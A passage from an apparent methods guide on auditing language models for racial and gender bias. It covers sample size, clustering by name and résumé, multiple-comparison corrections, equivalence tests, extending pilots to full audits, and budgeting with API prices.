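The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, which sets the 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In the running example, where n is 10,000, the audit can detect a gap of about 2.0 percentage points if the shortlisting rate is 50%. If the rate is 10%, it can detect a smaller gap, about 1.2 points, because answers vary less when 90% of them are no.

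But the 10,000 answers are not independent, because each group has only 40 names. If a model happens to like "Emily", that preference raises the results for all 250 of Emily's applications. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of calls per name, and ρ is the within-name correlation, the share of all variation in the answers that comes from differences between names in the same group. With 250 calls per name and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.02 = 5.98. The 10,000 calls therefore give about as much information as 1,670 independent calls, and the detectable gap rises to about 4.8 points. The table shows how the result depends on the design when the shortlisting rate is 50%.

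| Names per group | Calls per name | Within-name correlation | Design effect | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 250 | 0.001 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 250 | 0.02 | 5.98 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20.98 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.8 |

Adding names reduces the detectable gap much more than adding calls. Quadrupling the number of calls for the same 40 names reduces the gap only from 4.8 to 4.5 points, while spreading the original 10,000 calls over 200 names reduces it to 2.8 points. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group and put no name on more than 12 résumés.

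Even a correlation of 0.02 means that, at a 50% shortlisting rate, the rates for individual names typically differ from their group's average by about seven percentage points. Real models may be much more consistent. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* estimated the variation between names at only 0.004 standard deviations, which would make the design effect almost exactly 1. Correlations can also be higher than 0.02. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, estimated a correlation of 0.066 between results for the same test item, and its 8,387 results were worth about 870 independent ones. The auditor has to estimate the correlation from a pilot, because a guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

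These figures do not account for the gain from pairing on résumés. Every résumé appears under all 80 names, so differences between résumés cancel out when the groups are compared. If those differences accounted for 80% of the variation in answers, the detectable gap for independent calls would fall from 2.0 to 0.9 points, just below the one-point threshold. With a within-name correlation of 0.02, however, it would fall only from 4.8 to 4.5 points, because pairing does not remove differences between names. In that case, detecting a one-point gap would take nearly 800 names per group, even with unlimited calls.

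An audit that is too small can also exaggerate the gaps it finds. If the detectable gap is 4.8 points, an estimate must exceed about 3.4 points to be significant. A model with a true gap of one point will therefore usually pass, but whenever it fails, the published gap will be more than three times the true gap.

Simulation is more reliable than these formulas for a complicated design. The auditor generates artificial answers with the variation found in the pilot, adds a gap of one point between groups, runs the full analysis and repeats this a thousand times. The share of runs that detect the gap is the audit's power. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, includes a version of this method.

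### Clustering by name and by résumé

The same problem affects the final analysis. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the study were repeated, and the ordinary formula makes it too small when it treats every call as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out the standard corrections for language model tests, but many studies still omit them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that uncorrected standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that they are 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluations.

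Whether names and résumés should count as sources of error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Some models in its data may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all similar questions, because the second comparison also includes uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test.

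If an audit claims only that a model treated these 80 names differently on these 250 résumés, the remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers across repeated runs. If it makes a claim about Black-associated and White-associated names in general, the uncertainty interval must also account for the choice of names. Using the narrower interval to support the general claim is an old error in psychology, which *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls the "fixed-effect fallacy".

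A simple analysis avoids most of the problem. The auditor calculates the shortlisting rate for each name, then uses an ordinary t-test to compare the rates for the 40 Black-associated names with those for the 40 White-associated names. The sample size is then 80 names, however many calls the auditor made. Because every name appears on the same résumés, differences in résumé quality cannot affect the comparison. Keita and colleagues instead calculated a gap for each résumé and averaged the gaps, which suits a study with few résumés per name.

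Each of these methods allows for only one kind of clustering. To generalise to other names and other résumés, the auditor has to account for clustering by name and by résumé at the same time. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ignoring a second kind of clustering can make intervals too narrow. The auditor can resample both the names and the résumés thousands of times and measure how much the contrast varies.

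The other is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between groups together with the variation between names and between résumés:

log-odds of yes = α + β × Black + name effect + résumé effect

The log-odds is ln(r / (1 − r)), where r is the probability of a yes. This scale keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. "Black" is 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 for a White-associated one. α sets the overall level, and β is the difference in log-odds between the groups. The model treats the name and résumé effects as random draws from two bell curves and estimates the width of each curve. If individual names vary a lot, the interval around β widens. The auditor should convert β to percentage points, which readers will find easier to understand. Near a shortlisting rate of 50%, a β of 0.04 corresponds to about one percentage point.

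If the gap between groups may differ from one résumé to another, the model should also include a term for that variation, known as a random slope. Leaving it out can make the estimate of β look more precise than it is.

Keller and colleagues tested mixed-effects models on results from 22 language models and three question sets. According to NIST's *New Report*, the page that announced the study, this method often gave narrower intervals than simpler valid methods. It also separated inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent on one set than on the other. An auditor testing for bias could use the same breakdown to decide whether to add repeated runs, if answers to identical prompts are inconsistent, or more names, if results vary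 between names.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. For example, the model assumes that names vary equally in both groups, which may be false if one list contains rarer names. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the mixed-effects model with clustered standard errors calculated directly from the data. For the running example, the t-test on names is a simpler check. If the two analyses disagree substantially, the auditor should find out why before reporting either.

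### Correcting for many comparisons

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If an audit tests five unbiased models, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). With 36 tests, as in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the risk would be about 84% if the tests were independent.

Two common corrections are Holm's method, which limits the risk of even one false alarm to 5%, and the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. The table shows both methods applied to invented results for the five models.

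| p-value | Limit under Holm | Holm | Limit under Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Significant | 0.010 | Significant |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | Not significant | 0.020 | Significant |
| 0.028 | 0.0167 | Not significant | 0.030 | Significant |
| 0.200 | 0.025 | Not significant | 0.040 | Not significant |
| 0.600 | 0.050 | Not significant | 0.050 | Not significant |

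Holm's method goes down the list, smallest p-value first, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the last p-value within its limit and counts that result and all those before it as significant. In the running example, Holm identifies one biased model and Benjamini–Hochberg identifies three. Holm is the better choice here because readers will treat each result as a verdict on a named company's product. Benjamini–Hochberg better suits a broad search whose findings someone will test again.

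The auditor also has to decide which tests to correct together for multiple comparisons. Keita and colleagues made 555 salary comparisons for each of two simulated recruiters and corrected them in several smaller families. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects a stated list of primary tests and labels the rest exploratory. Both approaches are reasonable if the auditor chooses the families before seeing the data. Otherwise, moving a result into a smaller family can make it significant.

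### Combinations of groups

The number of tests grows fastest when an audit covers combinations of identities, such as Black women. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) examined 738 pairs of identities among 10,000 fictional Indian people whom language models assessed. They argue that audits often compare such combinations with the wrong baseline.

In one example, a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression than it rates Hindu men, the reference group. A Muslim woman with both differences is five points from the reference (√(3² + 4²)), farther than either difference alone would put her. This is exactly the distance the two separate biases produce together, so it is not evidence that the combination itself matters. Many audits would nevertheless report it as a special bias against Muslim women.

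To measure how often audits falsely flag combinations of identities, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets that contained biases tied to individual identities but no additional effects from combining them. The usual method, with a common significance test, flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset, all of them false. Their own method, which adds up the separate effects of each identity and then tests whether a combination departs from that sum, flagged an average of 0.09. When the researchers added real combination effects to the data, their method found 84% of them, compared with 32% for the usual method with an improved test.

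The new method's advantage was smaller when answers were whole numbers on a rating scale, because rounding can make combinations appear to have effects. On such data, it produced at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, well above its 5% target, though other published methods did so in at least 73%.

In real data from 13 models, the new method flagged 3.0% of combinations on average. In every model, the largest effects came from combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation. So some combination effects are real, but an audit with the wrong baseline will also report many false ones.

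In the running example, the corresponding quantity is the racial gap among women minus the racial gap among men. Each of the four groups has only 5,000 calls. Even if all calls are independent, the smallest detectable difference between the two gaps is therefore about 4.0 points, twice the figure for race alone. The auditor should report the result as exploratory unless the audit is much larger.

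### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test cannot show that a gap is small. For example, Keita and colleagues first tested how names and pronouns affected GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates with only eight résumés. Estimates for the male versions were $63 higher, with an interval from −$563 to $729. The difference was not significant, but the test could not rule out an effect as large as the $899 gap in their main study.

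An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the gap between groups is at least as large as a stated margin. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and rejects that assumption only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% significance level.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends that regulators use equivalence tests. With an ordinary test, a company benefits from supplying little data, because a small sample rarely reveals a gap. With a very large sample, the ordinary test flags even trivial gaps. Under an equivalence test, a fair model becomes more likely to pass as the data increase.

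The table shows four invented results for the running example, with a margin of one percentage point.

| Contrast (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | −3.5 to −1.3 | −3.3 to −1.5 | A gap larger than the margin |
| −0.6 | −1.0 to −0.2 | −0.9 to −0.3 | A real gap, but smaller than the margin |
| −0.2 | −1.0 to 0.6 | −0.9 to 0.5 | No material difference |
| −0.9 | −3.3 to 1.5 | −2.9 to 1.1 | Inconclusive |

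A difference can be statistically distinguishable from zero and still fall within the margin, as in the second row. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found such a difference in its hiring ratings, a small advantage for Black applicants. Its 95% interval just excluded zero before correction, but the 90% interval ruled out an advantage above 0.084 points, which was within the margin of 0.090 taken from Lukk's result.

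Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If all calls in the running example were independent and the shortlisting rate were 50%, the 90% interval would extend 1.16 points either way. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the interval would not fit within a one-point margin, so the audit could never show equivalence. Pairing on résumés might narrow the interval enough, but only if the name makes very little difference. An auditor who finds the interval too wide after collecting the data may be tempted to widen the margin, which would defeat its purpose. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) therefore requires auditors to declare the margin in advance.

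### An order of analysis

For the running example, the auditor could proceed in this order:

1. Count the valid, missing and unreadable answers for each model and group, and confirm that each model received every combination of name and résumé.
2. Rerun a random sample of prompts from both groups, mixed in with the main calls, and calculate the instability floor for each group and model.
3. Calculate the shortlisting rates and the contrast in percentage points, before fitting any statistical model.
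4. Plant a gap of one point in a copy of the data and check that the analysis recovers it.
5. Calculate intervals that allow for clustering by name and by résumé, and compare them with the t-test on names.
6. Test the five primary contrasts with Holm's correction.
7. Run an equivalence test on each contrast with the margin of one point.
8. Remove each name in turn and see whether any conclusion changes.
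9. Examine gender, job types and other secondary questions, and label the results exploratory.

### Signs that the analysis has gone wrong

An interval that widens as data accumulate is a clear warning. When Vohra and Ravikiran collected four times as many rankings, the interval from their mixed-effects model became five times wider. The model had attributed much of the variation to individual names, and because each name belongs to only one race, it could not separate the effects of names from the effect of race. They switched to a simpler analysis for all the data, and the interval then narrowed as expected. They disclosed the change, which matters because researchers can also switch methods after seeing a result to get one they prefer.

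If the mixed-effects model gives a much narrower interval than the t-test on names, the auditor may have left out the name effect or entered each call as a separate name. The auditor can check for this by repeatedly splitting the 40 White-associated names at random into two groups of 20 and testing for a difference between them. About 5% of these tests should be significant. A much higher share means that the analysis is treating ordinary differences between names as differences between groups.

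Accidental differences between prompts can look like group differences. In the pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, advice on controlled drugs changed in three of four cases when the patient was a Black woman on Medicaid, and in three of four when the patient had limited English. The researchers then found that the model had declined one of the original requests and that someone had reissued it with extra wording. This invalidated both comparisons and the pilot's measurement of the noise floor. Comparing the saved prompts automatically would have revealed the problem before anyone looked at the results.

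Auditors should also be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on one analytical choice. Keita and colleagues recalculated their salary gaps in 48 ways, for instance by removing extreme values or changing how they combined the résumés, and the salary estimates for men remained higher every time. If a gap appears in only a few versions of the analysis, the auditor should report how many versions they tried and treat the gap as a reason to run a new test.

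## Extending a pilot study to a full audit

A pilot study is a small version of an audit that tests whether the prompts, parser and analysis work together before the auditor pays for thousands of calls. *What is a pilot or feasibility study?*, a review of medical research, distinguishes internal pilots, whose data may count towards the final result, from external pilots, whose data the researchers set aside. An external pilot is usually better for a language model, because the auditor will have adjusted the prompts after seeing the pilot's answers, and rerunning prompts is cheap.

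### What a pilot can establish

A successful pilot shows that the method runs. If the pilot also finds a difference that random variation is unlikely to explain, it shows that an effect can appear in that model on the cases tested. It is weak evidence about the size of the effect, and it does not show whether an effect would appear in other models or on other cases.

Suppose the auditor in the running example starts with one model, eight names per group and 25 résumés, which makes 400 calls. At a shortlisting rate of 50%, the 95% interval for the contrast extends about 10 percentage points either way, even if the calls are independent. A measured gap of six points would then be compatible with no gap or with a gap of 15 points.

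Medical researchers face the same problem when they plan trials. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, accepts that a pilot can supply the standard deviation or success rate for a sample-size calculation, but argues that researchers should not take the target difference from it. The target in the running example therefore stays at one point. Estimates from small studies also tend to shrink. *Influence of pilot and small trials in meta-analyses of behavioral interventions* cites reductions of up to 70% when researchers enlarged small trials or moved them to more realistic settings. The rating advantage for Black claimants in Lukk's charitable-aid study was about twice the advantage *The Audit Decides the Verdict* later estimated in hiring.

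Gaebler and colleagues used early runs to plan the experiment in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their hiring audit. In those runs, ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point on the five-point scale, according to the paper's *Supplemental Material*. The researchers concluded from this that the planned experiment could detect differences of 0.1 points.

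### The stages of an extension

The auditor should begin by rerunning the pilot, unchanged, on the same model. If the result does not recur, the cause may be random variation, a change to the model or a mistake in the script, which are all easier to find while the study is small. The auditor can then fix the pilot's flaws, rerunning it after each fix to see whether the result changes.

Once the pilot needs no more repairs, the auditor freezes the protocol: the prompts, the names, the rules for excluding answers and the analysis code. The way the code draws random numbers can also affect the results. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews at first drew the random numbers for all their significance tests from one sequence, so adding a model changed the p-values of the others. One corrected p-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044 although its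 data had not changed. They then gave each comparison its own sequence.

The next step is to widen the audit one dimension at a time. If the auditor adds models, résumés and a new wording at once, any of the three could explain a change in the results. In the running example, the auditor could first give the pilot's 400 prompts to the other four models, which takes 1,600 calls, then add the remaining names and finally the remaining résumés.

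Every later run should include those 400 prompts. If the contrast changes when the auditor adds résumés, the results on the original prompts show whether the new résumés caused the change or whether the model now treats the old ones differently as well.

Finally, the auditor needs material that was not used to develop the audit. Gan and colleagues likewise recommend validating their method on held-out scenarios before using it to judge a deployed system. Holding back 50 of the 250 résumés would provide 2,000 calls per group for each model, enough to detect a gap of about 4.4 points if the calls are independent and half the answers are yes. Confirming a one-point gap would therefore usually require a new set of résumés and names at least as large as the main one.

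### Two hiring audits

Gaebler and colleagues published their audit of Texas teaching applications in 2024 with eight models and later extended it to eleven. Gao and colleagues' 2026 audit covers the same question on a larger scale, though they modelled it on field experiments with human employers, not on the Texas study.

| | Gaebler and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 801 real applications for teaching posts in one school district | Invented profiles for 6,006 entry-level job postings, four pairs per posting |
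| Models | Eight, later eleven, from three companies | Fourteen, from eight companies |
| Cue | Name, title and pronouns | Name |
| Answer | A written summary, then ratings from 1 to 5 | Yes or no |
| Temperature | Default | Zero |
| Gaps by race | Minority applicants rated higher, by up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations | From 2.12 points in favour of White names to 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
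| Gaps by gender | Women rated higher, by up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations | From 1.92 points in favour of men to 5.80 points in favour of women |

The effects in the Texas audit are harder to interpret because they are in standard deviations. When Gaebler and colleagues converted the ratings into hiring decisions, the gaps were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest cutoffs. The two audits therefore found gaps of similar size, though not always in the same direction.

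In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured men. Seven of the nine significant gaps in favour of Black names remained significant after correction for fourteen tests. Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues both suspect that post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, caused the gaps in favour of women and minority applicants, but neither team tested this by comparing the same model before and after post-training. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes the gaps in the Texas study as a possible overcorrection.

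However, model generation cannot explain all the differences in direction, because GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants in the Texas audit. The two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, since Gaebler and colleagues used a January 2024 version and Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023.

The audits also differ in nearly every row of the table, but checks by Gaebler and colleagues make some of those differences unlikely explanations for the different results. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minority applicants when Gaebler and colleagues omitted the written summary, left out the interviews, or replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The remaining possible explanations include the model version, the kind of job, the invented profiles and the yes-or-no format. In that format, GPT-3.5's output was "yes" for 91% of applicants, which left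 little room for differences among the stronger ones.

Changing the outcome and the cues may also reverse the result for a single model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini advanced women to interviews 1.85 points more often than men, but Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries for men. Keita and colleagues also used résumés that described men and women in different words, so the cues, the switch from interviews to salaries, or both may explain the reversal.

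The two hiring audits share three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku) but no applications. Giving those models the Texas applications with the yes-or-no prompt would help show whether the applications or the question caused the disagreement.

### From six pain cases to fifty-six

Young and Matthews extended their own study, which makes it easier to see what changed. They wanted to know whether language models show the same disparity as doctors in the United States, who treat pain less fully in minority patients than in White patients.

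In their pilot, Young and Matthews gave four small open-weight models six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each case appeared under eight identities, combining four races with two sexes. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a class of painkiller. But the cases included the patient's own rating, which two of the models copied in every answer and the other two copied in 83% and 61% of answers. A copied rating cannot differ between groups, so the pilot could have missed a bias in how the models assess pain. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a limb.

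In the main runs, the researchers either stated the patient's race and sex or signalled them only through a name, with two names per identity. They compared the answers for each identity with those for a White man in the same case. Across 2,880 answers, no difference remained statistically significant after correction, and every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point. The results for strong opioids were much less precise and could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

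Using two names per identity helped explain one apparent pattern. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but the average gap was 0.133 points in comparisons with Greg Baker and only 0.010 in comparisons with Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name in the study, the researchers might have reported a general bias against White men.

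The larger study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for less than $15 in API charges. Every configuration received the six original cases. Seventeen configurations, including the original four models, also received 50 cases that a clinician had written for an older test set called Q-Pain. Young and Matthews could therefore check whether the null result for pain ratings depended on the original cases or the original models. The opioid results are harder to compare because in Q-Pain the model decides whether to offer a particular drug and at what dose.

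None of the study's 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the full set. But 672 of them used only the six original cases, which were too few for any difference to be significant after that correction. The other 714 comparisons, divided equally among three outcomes on the 50 new cases, provide stronger evidence. The table shows how many of these 714 differences were equivalent to zero within different margins.

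| Outcome (238 comparisons each) | Within the wider margin | Within the tighter margin | Smallest margin that covers every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 within 0.5 points | 237 within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 within 10 percentage points | 170 within 5 percentage points | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose recommended | 222 within 10 percentage points | 118 within 5 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |

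The evidence against a material gap in pain ratings is therefore strong for these cases and prompts, but opioid decisions could still differ enough to matter. Nine of the 17 configurations also offered White men an opioid in at least 95% of answers, so their rate for any other group could be at most five percentage points higher.

Six differences remained significant after a narrower correction within one configuration, all in favour of Black patients. Four were differences in pain ratings of at most 0.17 points, too small to matter clinically. The other two came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. A gap that large would matter if it were real, but Young and Matthews did not preregister either study, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. All the analyses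 are therefore exploratory, and the DeepSeek gap needs to be tested on new cases.

Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. The share of answers recommending the high dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Gemma 3 recommended it about 24 percentage points more often when the researchers used a 16-bit copy through an API than when they ran a 4-bit copy on their own computer. The serving software, host and prompt template changed along with the numeric precision, so the increase cannot be attributed to any one of them. The differences between patients did not detectably change, but an auditor could not have known that without testing both copies.

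### How enlargement can mislead

Collecting more answers to the same few cases can enlarge an audit without making its conclusions more general. Young and Matthews used a test that treats each case as one observation. If identity has no effect, the difference on each case is equally likely to be positive or negative. Six cases allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, and all six differences have the same sign in only two of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or about 0.031, however many answers the researchers collect for each case. Holm's correction for seven identities requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/7, or about 0.007, which takes at least nine cases.

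Enlarging a pilot can also leave groups with different cases if the auditor collects new résumés for each group instead of putting every name on every résumé. Gao and colleagues doubt an earlier finding of no bias because the groups' résumés differed in education and experience. Discarding invalid answers can cause the same problem. In the enlarged Texas audit, Mixtral 8x7B gave unreadable answers 25.7% of the time, with a rate 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian applicants than for White ones. Its remaining ratings therefore covered somewhat different sets of applications for the two groups.

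Pooling results from models that behave differently can hide bias in all of them. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, extended a study of three OpenAI models to ten models from nine vendors. They reused the original children's sentences, about things like dolls and action figures, and asked each model to imagine the writer. The three original models had attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to girls far more often than stereotypically feminine sentences to boys. Two of the ten newer models showed this pattern, three showed the reverse, and five, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant difference.

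The gap was 23 points in the original direction for Mistral Small 4 and 30 points in the opposite direction for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on an index that is roughly the share of answers contradicting the stereotype. The average across all ten models was less than four points. Bolzoni and Capraro did not correct for testing ten models, but the Mistral and Gemini gaps would both remain statistically significant after Holm's correction. An auditor should report each model's result separately before giving any average.

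Extending only the pilots that found an effect exaggerates bias. Suppose many auditors pilot models with a true gap of one point, and each estimate has a standard error of two points. About 8% of the pilots will find a significant gap. Those estimates will all be at least 3.9 points in size, and about one in eleven will favour the wrong group. If only those auditors continue and combine the pilot data with the new data, the final estimates will still be too large on average. Analysing only the new data removes this error from each audit, but readers still won't know about the other 92% of pilots, so auditors should publish abandoned pilots too.

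### When not to enlarge a pilot

Before the pilot, auditors should set rules for which results would make them stop. *Consolidated guidance for behavioral intervention pilot and feasibility studies* calls these rules progression criteria and allows three decisions: proceed, proceed with changes, or stop. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* warns that a small pilot can miss a strict threshold by chance, which is a good reason to include "proceed with changes" as an option. The table gives illustrative criteria for the running example.

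| Pilot result | Enlarge | Fix and repeat the pilot | Do not enlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers | 20% to 80% | 5% to 20%, or 80% to 95% | Below 5% or above 95%, even with different résumés |
| Invalid answers | Under 1%, and similar in both groups | 1% to 5%, or unequal between groups | Over 5%, even with a clearer prompt |
| Group that the model infers from the names | Usually the intended one | Often unclear | Still unclear with new names |
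| Smallest gap that an affordable full audit could detect | One point or less | One to two points | More than two points, even with a better design |

The last row depends on the variation between names and résumés, which a pilot of 16 names can estimate only roughly. If the result is close to a limit, the auditor should pilot more names before deciding.

The criteria do not include whether the pilot found a significant gap, because a pilot of 400 calls will usually miss a gap of a few points, and a larger audit that finds no material difference is also useful. But adding calls does not help when the answers cannot vary. Llama 3.2, one of the four models in the original pain study, gave each case the same pain rating regardless of who the patient was or how many times the researchers asked. Its lack of a gap reveals little about how it would treat patients if the task allowed its answers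 to vary, so the auditor should change the task before adding calls.

Even a pilot that meets every criterion may not be worth enlarging. The employer may already have stopped using the model, or a recent audit may have answered the same question with the same kind of applications. The auditor may also not find enough suitable names to support a claim about Black and White applicants in general. In that case, the auditor can still publish the pilot as a test of the names it used.

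## Budget, funding and access

Once a pilot has met its criteria, the auditor has to pay for the full audit. API charges are often small. Most of the money goes to the people who write and check the test material, label free text and analyse the results.

### Costing the running example

If the auditor in the running example draws five answers to every prompt from each of the five models, the audit takes 500,000 calls. If each call sends 1,000 tokens and returns 20, the input comes to 500 million tokens and the output to 10 million. At assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the input costs $500 and the output $50, for a total of $550. Providers charge for reasoning tokens as output, so an average of 800 per call would add 400 million tokens and $2,000.

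Labelling costs far more. If the auditor also collects 10,000 written justifications and has three people label each one at an assumed $0.50 per label, the labels cost $15,000. The price of a label depends on the annotator's pay and speed. An annotator who earns $15 an hour and labels 30 justifications an hour costs $0.50 per label, before any platform fee. A doctor who charges $150 an hour and works at the same speed costs $5 per label.

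A model judge could label the 10,000 justifications for about $16, assuming 1,500 input and 20 output tokens each. But checking the judge on 400 answers for each combination of model and group, with three human labels per answer, would cost $6,000.

The $550 may be better spent on more names than on five draws per prompt. The same 500,000 calls would cover 200 names per group with one draw each, which would detect smaller gaps if results vary noticeably between names.

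### Current prices

The assumed prices are for Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The table applies other prices from autumn 2026 to one model's share of the running example (100,000 calls). The OpenAI prices come from OpenAI's *Pricing*, and the Fable 5.2 price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 100,000 calls | With 800 reasoning tokens per call |
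|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 | $6 | $38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $22 | $118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | $110 | $510 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $220 | $1,020 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $440 | $2,040 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $880 | $4,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1,100 | $5,100 |

The choice of models can therefore change the cost of an audit almost 200-fold. The audit should cover the models that employers use, even when they are expensive.

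Prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. Google lists rates for one model that will double on 1 January 2027, so an audit using that model would cost twice as much if it were delayed from December to January. A budget should give the date of its prices and leave a margin for changes.

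Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half price for batch jobs, which return answers later. That would reduce the basic cost of the running example to $275. Caching, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed, can save more. On most Claude models, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. But caching works only up to the first difference between prompts, so a name at the top of a résumé prevents reuse of everything below it. Moving the name to the bottom would save money but make the résumé less realistic.

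Google uses content from its free tier, but not its paid tier, to improve its products. An auditor who saves money by running unpublished test items through the free tier may therefore be giving them to the company under audit.

### A real ledger

Young and Matthews published the spending ledger for their audit of pain management. Their own workstation produced 17,520 of the 58,080 responses they analysed, and a free hosted model produced 3,120. The other 37,440 cost $14.68, or about $0.39 per thousand. Connection tests and discarded early responses brought the total to $15.18.

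The paid responses were cheap mainly because most came from small or open-weight models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $0.96 per thousand responses, close to the $1.10 per thousand calls in the running example.

Nearly half of the $14.68 went on a single configuration, GLM-4.6 with reasoning on. Reasoning raised the average output from 60 tokens to 1,325, which increased the cost of the same number of responses from $0.50 to $6.81. The running example's 800 reasoning tokens could therefore be too few for some models. On 46 occasions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used its full allowance of 6,000 tokens without producing a usable answer. Those failures accounted for about 7% of that configuration's output tokens. An auditor should measure the length of reasoning in the pilot and budget for failures.

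Young and Matthews also had their program check total spending against a limit before every request. They set the limit at $15, then raised it to $16 so the last configuration could finish. This check prevents a faulty script from spending the whole budget overnight.

### What the ledger leaves out

The $14.68 excludes the workstation, its electricity and the researchers' time. It also includes no expert review, because no clinician reviewed the researchers' own six cases and the creators of Q-Pain had already done the review for the other 50.

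The next table gives a fuller budget for the running example. All of its prices are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| API calls, with reasoning | 500,000 calls | $2,550 |
| Human labels | 30,000 at $0.50 | $15,000 |
| Staff | One researcher for three months at $8,000 a month | $24,000 |
| Check of what the names signal | 40 people for half an hour at $15 an hour | $300 |
| Expert review of the résumés | Two recruiters for 20 hours each at $60 an hour | $2,400 |
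| Translation into one other language | 250 résumés of 400 words at $0.15 a word | $15,000 |
| **Total** | | **$59,250** |

API calls make up about 4% of this total. Dropping the written justifications would save six times as much as dropping every call.

The auditor will also have to repeat the audit when a provider replaces a model. Each repeat would cost $12,550: $2,550 to repeat the calls, $6,000 to recheck the model judge and $4,000 to pay the researcher for two weeks. If a funder pays for only one audit, the result may soon be out of date.

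### Choosing queries adaptively

Some audits can't make many queries, because the provider limits them or because each one is a long task. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called BAFA that uses the answers so far to choose the next queries. BAFA applies to models that give each text a score, such as a toxicity rating for a comment.

The auditor needs a pool of texts whose group and correct label are already known. The aim is to estimate the gap between two groups in AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. BAFA works in rounds:

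1. Send the audited model a small sample covering both groups, and record its scores.
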